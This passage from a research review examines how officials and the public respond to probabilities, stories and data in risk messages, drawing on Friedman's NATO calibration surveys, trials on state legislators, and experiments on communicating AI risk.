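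Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later analysed a much larger set of such estimates. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took his surveys at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results don't come only from officials who like taking surveys.

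The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. Statements they rated as more probable were more often true, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Ninety-six per cent of them would have scored better if all their answers had been less extreme.

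Officials who used phrases were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman found no meaningful difference between words and numbers in this larger dataset, which makes the worse results for numbers in the 2017 experiment less certain. An adviser is therefore unlikely to cure overconfidence by avoiding percentages.

A short warning helped more. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began, which took about two minutes, while 643 others went straight to the questions. Those who read the warning scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering "50%" every time. The officials took the survey only once, immediately after reading the warning,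 so Friedman couldn't measure whether the effect lasted.

Another experiment within the surveys is more directly relevant to how advisers phrase questions. Friedman wrote 280 pairs of opposite statements, and no official saw both statements in a pair. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average estimates for the two statements in a pair should add up to about 100%. Across the pairs, they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280.

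This differs from the result for the Toronto medical students, whose estimates of a patient's chances of survival and death added up to 99%. Perhaps the students considered both outcomes because death is the obvious alternative to survival, whereas officials asked about Boko Haram thought less about ISIS. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with survey statements. In either case, asking an official how likely a particular danger is may raise the estimate, even without a story about it.

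Friedman recommends asking about several explanations at once. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. He thinks asking mainly whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this mistake more likely. Asking what the tubes were for would have included rockets among the possible explanations.

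These surveys measured quick impressions, and careful analysis can produce quite different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whom Friedman cites, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident overall. An official who forms a view during a half-hour briefing is probably more like Friedman's participants than like those analysts.

### Twenty per cent or twenty in a hundred

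The form in which an adviser gives a probability can also change how people respond. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians about a psychiatric patient who might become violent after leaving hospital. Some read that violence was "20% likely", and others that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) reports that clinicians who read the "20 out of 100" version were more likely to keep the patient in hospital. They also judged him more dangerous, according to *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*.

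The proposed explanation is that a frequency is easier to picture than a percentage. Reading "20 out of 100 patients" brings to mind actual people doing something violent more readily than reading "a 20% likelihood". If that is right, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. Monahan and colleagues tested both on 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. Both made the psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. Because the effect appeared in just one subgroup, it needs another test before anyone relies on it. Still, these psychologists' workplaces gave them the most practice at judging dangerous patients, so the study provides little evidence that experience removes the effect.

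This complicates the case for frequencies, which greatly reduced the conjunction fallacy when the same person judged both descriptions. They also help with other calculations. A systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, found five studies in which health professionals interpreted test results more accurately when given frequencies rather than probabilities.

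Suppose 1% of orders for synthetic DNA are dangerous, and a screening system flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the harmless ones. It isn't obvious from those percentages how likely a flagged order is to be dangerous. It's easier to see with counts. Out of 1,000 orders, 10 are dangerous, and the system flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged orders, or about 8%, are dangerous. Frequencies can therefore help an official reason correctly about a risk, though they can also make the risk feel larger.

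Whichever format an adviser picks, the number needs to come with a population and a time period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over a plain "10% chance", which doesn't specify who is at risk or over what period.

The format also affects the numbers people give. In a survey of 2,500 people for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants estimated a fictional person's risk of dying from the disease as a percentage, a number out of 100 or a number out of 1,000. The average estimates differed between all three formats, even after conversion to the same scale. An official comparing two experts' figures should check that both used the same format.

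### Fear and small probabilities

A more serious problem with reporting odds is that a frightened audience may hardly use them. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), a legal scholar's study of how law responds to fear, describes people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and disregard how unlikely it is when the danger arouses strong emotion.

Much of the argument goes back to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which proposed that when an outcome evokes strong emotion, people respond sharply to the difference between no chance and some chance but weakly to differences between intermediate probabilities. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes one of the tests, in which participants said what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat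 was a $20 penalty, people offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser report similar results in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011). After a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water, people would pay no more to remove a risk than to remove one a tenth as large. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless shock as to accept a certain one.

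A Swiss experiment helps explain how this happens. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid various side effects of a drug. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, and then chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives an expected loss of 3 francs for the first drug and 2.5 for the second, so the second is better. A student who ignores the probabilities will pick the first, because they mind fever less.

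When the researchers replaced the side effects with the sums of money each student had named, the students changed their choices 46% of the time on average. Their choices more often fitted the multiplication when they involved money, and a comparison of the worst outcomes when they involved side effects. In a later experiment, participants also paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

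Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred an unexciting prize to an emotionally appealing one when both were certain, but preferred the appealing one when the chance of winning was low. That finding has not held up. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known experiments, found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. This weakens the broader theory, but it doesn't overturn the results on shocks and arsenic, because the failed replication concerned attractive prizes. People may also have paid part of the $7 to avoid worrying, which can be nearly as bad at 1% as at 99%.

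Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probabilities as well, partly because they answer to a frightened public. They discuss shark attacks, terrorism, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State and Alar, a chemical farmers used on apples. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein makes a similar case about the law's response to terrorism. But these examples can't show what the officials themselves believed, because a minister who thinks a danger is tiny may still act on it if voters are afraid.

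The 2017 experiment is a more direct test, and the officials did use the odds. They generally opposed the proposals when the stated chances were poor and supported them when they were good, even though the proposals involved hostages and possible civilian deaths. In the rescue, however, the chance that the hostages were at the compound ranged only from 50% to 80%. Probability neglect should matter most for small chances, such as the difference between a 0.3% and a 1.5% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The officials also read a calm text that ended with a list of the chances, which is about the easiest setting for paying attention to them. So trained officials don't always ignore odds when lives are at stake, but these studies didn't test them on an unlikely and terrifying outcome.

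### Odds attached to a story

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser compared numerical probabilities with verbal ones, and gave every participant a concrete scenario. The rescue proposal described the captors, the location, the plan and a sequence of steps, with a chance attached to most of the steps. That makes it much closer to Kaplan and Garrick's definition of a risk than to a bare probability. The study's results suggest that officials given a scenario can use numerical odds for its steps. They don't show how officials would respond to a number alone, or to a scenario without odds.

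Monahan and colleagues came closer to that comparison by varying how vividly they described the violence, but every psychologist still received a stated risk. A direct test would randomly assign officials to receive a scenario, a bare probability, both or neither, and then ask all of them how likely the same events were. Researchers could score those estimates if the events resolved within a year or so, and could ask again some months later to see whether any change had lasted.

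## Randomised trials of stories and data on American legislators

Several trials on American politicians have compared a story with facts or figures, and one of them was about AI. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, ran the AI trial with a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting them to a webinar on AI that December.

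### Opening an email about AI

Each legislator received one of six versions of the email, assigned at random. Some versions contained a narrative, which in these trials usually means a message built around characters and a plot. One narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about the growing competition between the United States and China. Other versions offered expert information in neutral language, with fact sheets. The emails also differed in whether they stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. The control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

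Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Narratives raised engagement by about 30% over the control email. Expert information did about as well, which surprised the researchers because people who work on AI policy emphasize technical expertise so heavily. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics among legislators in both parties.

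The tie between stories and fact sheets is more useful to an adviser than the 30% increase over the control email. That email contained almost nothing about AI, so any message with some substance might have drawn more responses. The increase is also relative, so if 30 in every 1,000 legislators would have responded to the control email, a 30% rise means 39 in every 1,000.

The trial provides good evidence about attention but none about belief, accuracy or policy. Nobody asked the legislators what they believed about AI before or after the email. A legislator who clicked on the Williams story may have become worried about facial recognition, or may have decided that catching criminals justified one wrongful arrest. The click may also have come from an aide.

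Legislators engaged more with the emails, whichever message they received, in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in well-resourced legislatures. Some legislatures have many full-time staff, while others meet for only a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information are probably the ones that most need it.

Legislators' attention can also be very shallow. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child abuse and neglect and their effects on mental health. About 19% of the legislators' offices opened the first email, as recorded by an invisible image in it, 3.2% clicked through to a one-page brief, and 16 offices nationwide asked for a consultation.

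This trial compared three sets of figures, none presented with a story: national figures on childhood adversity, figures for the legislator's own state, and state figures combined with an estimate of what child maltreatment cost the state's public services.

| Evidence in the first email | Opened the email | Clicked on the brief |
|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 3.2% |
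| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% |

The emails that mentioned costs probably had a higher open rate because the words "economic impact" were in the subject line, which people use to decide whether to open an email. Those emails didn't get more clicks. The increase in opens came entirely from Democrats, who opened 28.4% of the emails that mentioned costs and 19.3% of those with national figures. Republicans opened 17.4% and 17.8%, respectively.

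Even the effect on opening is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned each state a single version to stop colleagues from sharing different ones, which left only fifty units to compare. A few states with unusually keen readers could produce the gap by chance. When the analysis accounted for assignment by state, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The result for Republicans is odd because, in earlier surveys, Republican legislators valued economic evidence about mental health more than Democrats did. Politicians may not open what they say they want to read, which is a reason for caution about trials that rely on asking them.

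### Briefs that officials said they would use

In a 2011 trial by Brownson and colleagues, 291 legislators, legislative staff and state administrators each received one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, according to *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2016). Two briefs featured personal stories and two featured percentages, and each kind came with either state or local data. All four included the same material on deaths from the disease, the benefits of mammograms and recommended policies, so the trial compared data with data plus a story.

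Readers found every version clear and credible. On a five-point scale, their average likelihood of using the brief was between 3.3 and 3.4 for both the story and data versions. But when the briefs included state figures, legislators rated the data version higher (4.1, versus 3.1 for the story), while staff rated the story higher (3.4, versus 2.5 for the data).

If that split is real, it creates a practical problem, because an aide may decide which briefs reach the legislator. But the finding needs to be replicated before anyone plans around it. Dividing 291 people among three occupations and four briefs leaves about 24 in each group, and the margin of error on each of these averages was around half a point in either direction.

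*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) separated stories from figures more cleanly. In the study, 331 elected local officials, such as mayors, councillors and county commissioners, each read one of four briefs about using planning rules to reduce obesity. The first was a standard plain-language summary of the kind health experts write. The second presented the risks through simple comparisons and graphics. The third told a story about people in similar situations who lived in different places, one zoned only for family houses and the other for a mixture of uses. The fourth combined the story with the risk figures.

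| Share of officials who agreed that | Standard | Risk figures | Story | Story and risk figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief was easy to understand | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| It held their attention | 73.2% | 80.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| It affected them emotionally | 25.6% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| It was believable | 80.5% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| It gave governments a strong reason to act | 58.5% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 42.2% |
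| They were likely to use it | 42.7% | 46.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% |

Of the seven ratings the researchers compared, only the one about a strong reason to act differed by more than chance would explain. Officials who read the story were little more than half as likely to see such a reason as those who read the standard brief. The difference had a p-value of 0.004 and would remain statistically significant after correction for the seven comparisons.

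Part of the gap may still come from a chance imbalance between the groups. Social conservatives made up 29% of the officials who read the standard brief and 45% of those who read the story, and conservatives may be less keen on planning rules to reduce obesity. But even if every conservative had rejected the case for action and everyone else had accepted it, the imbalance would account for only 16 of the 27 percentage points.

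Perhaps the story showed what it is like to live without shops or pavements nearby, but gave officials little reason to think that new rules would make residents healthier. A scenario about AI could have the same weakness. An official may easily picture the epidemic in 2028 and still see no reason to think that screening DNA orders would prevent it.

Dodson and colleagues recommend including local data whenever possible. Among their participants, officials who said local data mattered in choosing what to work on had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. This estimate is very imprecise, because only about 25 officials rated local data as less than important. It also compares officials who already held different views, so it doesn't show that adding local data would make a brief more appealing to any of them. In Purtle and colleagues' trial, adding state data didn't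 increase the email open rate.

### Arguing with one boy's story

In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) asked state legislators to write down their thoughts after reading a story, to find out why a story might fail. The subject was food deserts, poor areas with no supermarket close by. Some of the 496 legislators read about Jason, a real boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight in a neighbourhood where healthy food was scarce and expensive. Others read much the same account of Philadelphia's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States. A control group read nothing.

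Jason's story without the map provoked the most opposition. Legislators who read it wrote an average of 0.46 counterarguments each, such as doubts that a supermarket would solve Jason's problem. Adding the map cut the average to 0.22. The story about the city's children drew 0.19 without the map and 0.22 with it. The map also led legislators who read Jason's story to write more about causes outside his control.

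A plausible reason is that one boy may be unusual, and the map showed that neighbourhoods like his were common. Telling an official how likely a scenario is similarly helps them judge how much weight to give it. The comparison is limited because a map of food deserts shows how widespread a problem already is, while a probability concerns something that may never happen.

The effects on policy support were much less clear. The legislators rated three policies on a five-point scale, including grants to help independent grocers sell healthy food. Average support for the grants was 3.10 after Jason's story alone and 3.35 after his story with the map. After the story about the city's children, it was 3.61 without the map and 3.34 with it. Adding the map seemed to raise support after Jason's story and lower it after the children's story by about the same amount, but the researchers couldn't distinguish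 the increase after Jason's story from chance. No version produced reliably more support for any of the three policies than reading nothing did.

Niederdeppe and colleagues argue that the messages affected support by changing how much legislators argued back. Legislators who wrote more counterarguments supported the policies less. But people who already dislike a policy will also write more arguments against it, so the causation could run in the other direction. The evidence that a lone individual's story prompts more counterarguments is stronger, because it comes directly from the random assignment.

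### A childcare story that backfired

In a larger trial, *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found signs that a story could harm its cause. They tested messages about state funding for childcare on 623 legislators in the autumn of 2019. One group read a story about a couple in Denver who couldn't find good, affordable care for their two young children, which kept the mother from returning to work. The story also explained how particular policies would help. A second group read the same argument without characters, a third read both the argument and a shortened story, and a control group read neither.

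The legislators then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the policies, their intention to act (for example, by introducing a policy for debate), and their agreement with arguments on each side.

| Effect of the story on | Compared with no message | Compared with the plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 (within chance) | −0.31 (within chance) |
| Intention to act | −0.36 | −0.24 (within chance) |
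| Agreement with arguments in favour | −0.30 (within chance) | −0.37 |
| Agreement with arguments against | +0.42 | +0.49 |

Every difference was unfavourable to the story. It reduced agreement with the arguments in favour by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 0.70 points more among fiscal conservatives than among fiscal liberals. Its effects on the other three outcomes did not reliably differ by party or ideology. These effects were small compared with the existing party divide. Republicans supported the policies nearly three points less than Democrats did, whatever they read.

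In this trial, Winett and colleagues found no reliable change in support overall and no reliable difference between the parties in how the story affected it. The p-value for the overall result implies a range for the effect from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.15, so a large gain is unlikely, but a moderate loss is quite possible. Purtle and colleagues later described the trial as evidence that stories lowered support among Republican legislators and raised it among Democrats, but Winett and colleagues reported neither effect.

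The evidence for harm is only suggestive. The fall in intentions barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message. This may have affected the results, because it removed the least patient people from the groups that read a message but not from the control group, which had no message to read.

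Winett and colleagues had good reason to expect better, because the same messages had just worked on the general public. There the story had raised support regardless of party, and it had persuaded initially unsympathetic people more than the plain argument had. They suggest several reasons why legislators were different:

- Many had already debated childcare and had voting records to defend.
- They had to weigh the policies against the rest of the state's budget.
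- Politicians tell stories to advance their own policies, so they may be more suspicious when somebody else does it.
- The messages stressed fairness to families with the least, which may have appealed less to conservatives.
- Liberals started with an average support of 6.36 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

The trial can't show which of these explanations is right. Earlier researchers had also warned that stories about parents returning to work encourage people to think of childcare as storage for children. But the plain argument, which put less emphasis on work, didn't raise support either.

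Several of the explanations depend on legislators having settled views, which few had on AI in 2021. That may be why Schiff and Schiff found no difference between the parties, but one may emerge. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, because AI had looked like a bipartisan issue but was showing signs of becoming less so. If AI comes to divide the parties as childcare does, a story that once interested both equally could start to strengthen opposition in one of them.

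### From hardship today to catastrophe later

Most legislators never answered these surveys. The response rate was 6.8% for the food-desert trial, roughly 10% for the childcare trial and 35% for Brownson and colleagues' trial. Fewer than one in twenty of the local officials whom Dodson and colleagues invited completed the survey. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the people who took part, but we can't infer from it how the others would have reacted, and they probably differed from the participants. Democrats made up 60% of the participants in Niederdeppe and colleagues' trial but held 43% of state legislative seats at the time, and the researchers suspected that legislators already worried about childhood obesity were more likely to join. A survey about AI catastrophe would probably attract the legislators who already take it seriously, but an adviser most needs to know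 how the rest would react.

The subject matter of these trials is an even bigger obstacle to applying their results to warnings about AI. The stories of Jason and Alisha described current hardships that most politicians could compare with the lives of people in their own districts. Even the AI trial used a man's actual arrest. Legislators have much less to compare with a scenario set in 2028. They might be less inclined to argue with it, since no one has seen the events happen or fail to happen, but they might also find it easier to dismiss as fiction. The figures in the trials also described how common or costly a problem was, rather than the chance of a future event.

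People may also respond differently when a subject is new to them. Petkovic and colleagues describe a trial by Masset and colleagues on readers of policy briefs about international development, some of whom influenced policy. A brief led more people to form an opinion about the strength of the evidence, but it hardly changed existing opinions. Half of the participants dropped out before the first follow-up, so the result is quite uncertain. If it holds for AI, a legislator's first briefing may matter much more than later ones, and a misleading first briefing may be hard to correct.

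None of these trials on legislators and local officials tested whether a message made their beliefs more accurate. This would have been easy for some topics. For example, more than 13 million Americans lived in food deserts at the time of Niederdeppe and colleagues' trial, and the researchers could have asked legislators to estimate the number. A legislator moved by Jason's story might have guessed 100 million, while one who thought him unusual might have guessed 1 million. A question about support for grocery grants would not have revealed either error.

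Petkovic and colleagues report a trial in which Carrasco-Labra and colleagues measured understanding in this way among health professionals, researchers and people who write clinical guidelines. Changing the layout of a table of results raised the share who could correctly work out a difference in risk by 63 percentage points, a far larger effect than any story or data brief had on legislators' opinions.

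Legislators may not seek accurate information even when it would help them. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment on whether state legislators respond to public opinion. He found that most did not care about learning it, and so misjudged it. Public opinion affects their chances of re-election, so they are unlikely to put more effort into learning the yearly risk of an epidemic.

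The surveys also measured reactions soon after people read the messages. Winett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which stories had about the same effect after an average of two weeks as they did immediately. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a story to have a lasting effect, but legislation can take months or years.

### Fifteen minutes in person

The political scientist Adam Zelizer avoided some of these problems by briefing legislators himself and then watching what they did in public. He worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed southern state. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports a field experiment in which legislators received research on randomly chosen bills.

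Zelizer describes his method in Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast interview. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. The legislators got a research report of about a page, and the discussion took around 15 minutes. Zelizer then checked who had co-sponsored the bills, meaning they had publicly added their names in support. The briefings added about one co-sponsor for every 20 legislators.

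This is the only trial here in which information changed a public act. It is also easier to interpret than a survey, because co-sponsorship is on the record and doesn't depend on who responds. But Zelizer did not compare stories with data, and a personal meeting differs from an email in many ways. He also had the Speaker's approval and the backing of colleagues the legislators knew, which an outside campaigner with a scenario about AI would usually lack.

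Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and tested whether the information spread. Legislators in that state shared offices, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer had a desk there and noticed that the assistants talked all day. Combining the results from both years, he estimated that briefing one legislator affected their office mate about 60% as much as it affected the legislator he had met. For every 33 legislators he briefed, one office mate became a co-sponsor. This suggests that trials that measure only a message's recipient may miss part of its effect.

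He cautions against applying that figure to contested issues, on which legislators already know more and have firmer views. Veterans' bills are popular and rarely divide the parties, so the briefings had little opposition to overcome. A bill to restrict powerful AI companies would face well-funded lobbying and would probably be politically riskier for a legislator to support.

Co-sponsoring a bill also doesn't ensure that it becomes law. One of the bills concerned students training to become military officers. The state's scholarship covered a fixed number of course credits, and military classes counted towards the limit, so these students could lose their funding a term or two before they graduated. The bill would have exempted the military classes. Hardly any politician would want to be seen opposing it, but it failed because it would have cost the state perhaps half a million dollars.

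## Messages about AI risk tested on the public

Most experiments on messages about AI risk have used members of the public, whom researchers can recruit online by the thousand. A message that works on the public may fail on legislators, as the childcare story in Winett and colleagues' trial did. But legislators presumably forget numbers and picture victims much as other people do, even if they argue back more, so these experiments can still help explain how a message works.

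Voters' reactions also matter to politicians directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public thinks unimportant, and that public concern can change this. In June 2025, people in five countries still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### One victim or many

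Tabi Ward's honours project, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested the common advice that campaigners should illustrate a danger with one person's story. Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed by AI. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to show the problem's scale. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

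Concern rose whichever story people read. It rose 0.06 points more on the scale after stories about a single victim, but a sample this large can detect differences too small to matter much in practice. Everyone read a story, so part of the overall rise may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

Readers found the stories about one victim more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed 0.04 points of the 0.06-point effect to this. The remaining 0.02 could have been due to chance, so the researchers concluded that vividness explained the whole effect. They may be right, but they randomised which victims people read about, not how vivid people found the stories. People whom a story worried more, for whatever reason, may also have rated it as more vivid.

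The researchers measured readers' concern, not how likely they thought the harms were. A reader can become more worried about chemical weapons without thinking an attack is more likely, so the result doesn't show whether the stories made anyone's beliefs more or less accurate.

The most compelling story was about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, which is mildly encouraging for people who write scenarios. Extinction is harder to present through one victim because it would kill billions. Ward and colleagues suggest using analogies that are easy to picture, such as AI systems that earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them, but didn't test any.

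### A forecast split into parts

The way a message presents numbers can also make the same danger feel smaller. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments in China on forecasts of job losses. In the first, 322 people read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some saw only this total. Others also saw a list of industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, manufacturing and sales, with no figure for any of them (the "factor" frame). In the "probability" frame, the list also divided the 58% among the industries, with about 8% for logistics, 7% for manufacturing and 9% for sales, for example.

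People who saw the divided figures thought mass unemployment was less likely and AI less threatening than the other two groups did. The group that saw only the total and the group that saw the list without figures found AI about equally threatening.

The effect recurred in all the later experiments. In one, people who saw divided figures rated the threat from AI at 4.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for people who saw the list alone. The researchers then tried a forecast with only two parts, the service industry and everything else. People who saw figures for both parts put the likelihood of AI unemployment at 57 out of 100, while those who saw only a total put it at 62, although the two parts added up to 59% and the total shown alone was 58%.

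Wu and colleagues think that people average the parts when they should add them. Someone who reads "29%" and "30%" is left with an impression of roughly 30%, whereas each industry on a list without figures seems like one more piece of evidence. The wording may also have contributed by confusing some readers. In the English translation, about 8% of the jobs replaced by AI would come from logistics. Taken literally, that is a share of the lost jobs, and such shares should add up to 100%, not 58%.

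In the one experiment that measured tolerance of ambiguity, divided figures made people feel less threatened only if they were comfortable with ambiguous information. In the last two experiments, these figures also increased support for AI research and development and made people more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI.

These results don't show that a bare probability reassures people. The 58% was a share of jobs, not the chance of an event, and people who saw it alone felt as threatened as those who saw the list of industries. But the results do raise a problem for advisers who follow Kaplan and Garrick in giving officials a list of scenarios with a probability for each. If an adviser splits a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic into five routes at 0.3% each, the official may think the danger is smaller than 1.5%. Stating the total as well may not prevent this, since Wu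 and colleagues' participants had seen the total first.

Naming the industries made no reliable difference to the estimate, and adding figures lowered it. These results also fit poorly with support theory, which predicts that listing what an event covers will raise its judged probability.

### Extinction compared with everyday harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the experiments. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

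The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi published these results in April 2025, so the levels of worry may be out of date. A headline also contains much less information than a scenario.

An experiment on 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about AI catastrophe with a control group. All three messages raised readers' estimates of the risk, and the fearful one raised them most. All three also increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful message increased it most, partly because it gave readers more confidence that regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

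So the most alarming message isn't always the best at winning support for a law. People also need to believe that the law would help, and the obesity story in Dodson and colleagues' trial may not have convinced them of that.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

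Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method only ranks messages against one another. Respondents had to choose the most and least compelling messages even if they found all 18 persuasive, or none. The researchers didn't measure whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to sign a petition. The results are therefore compatible with the other experiments, in which warnings of catastrophe increased people's fear of one, because people can come to fear extinction more and still be more willing to write to their representative about their children.

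Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and they hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the gravest risks. They argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. They didn't examine any of these explanations in the message test.

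Their aims give them no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they chose the messages, and with only three per theme, one poor choice can drag down the average. This happened with mental health, where the weakest message came from somebody who said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score would have been about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

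Even a theme that tests well with the public may not put much pressure on legislators. People in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected this worry to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the arguments and counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies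 developed it largely unimpeded.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose their estimates from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Describing this as a rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was, because the mean rose by only 6 percentage points and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. On average, estimates rose most among people who knew little about the subject.

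| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other participant had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Participants rated their familiarity only after the event, which may have affected how much they thought they had known.

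The study had no control group, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The surveys don't show whether the effect lasted beyond that evening.

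Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. They may have, but the new beliefs aren't necessarily more accurate.

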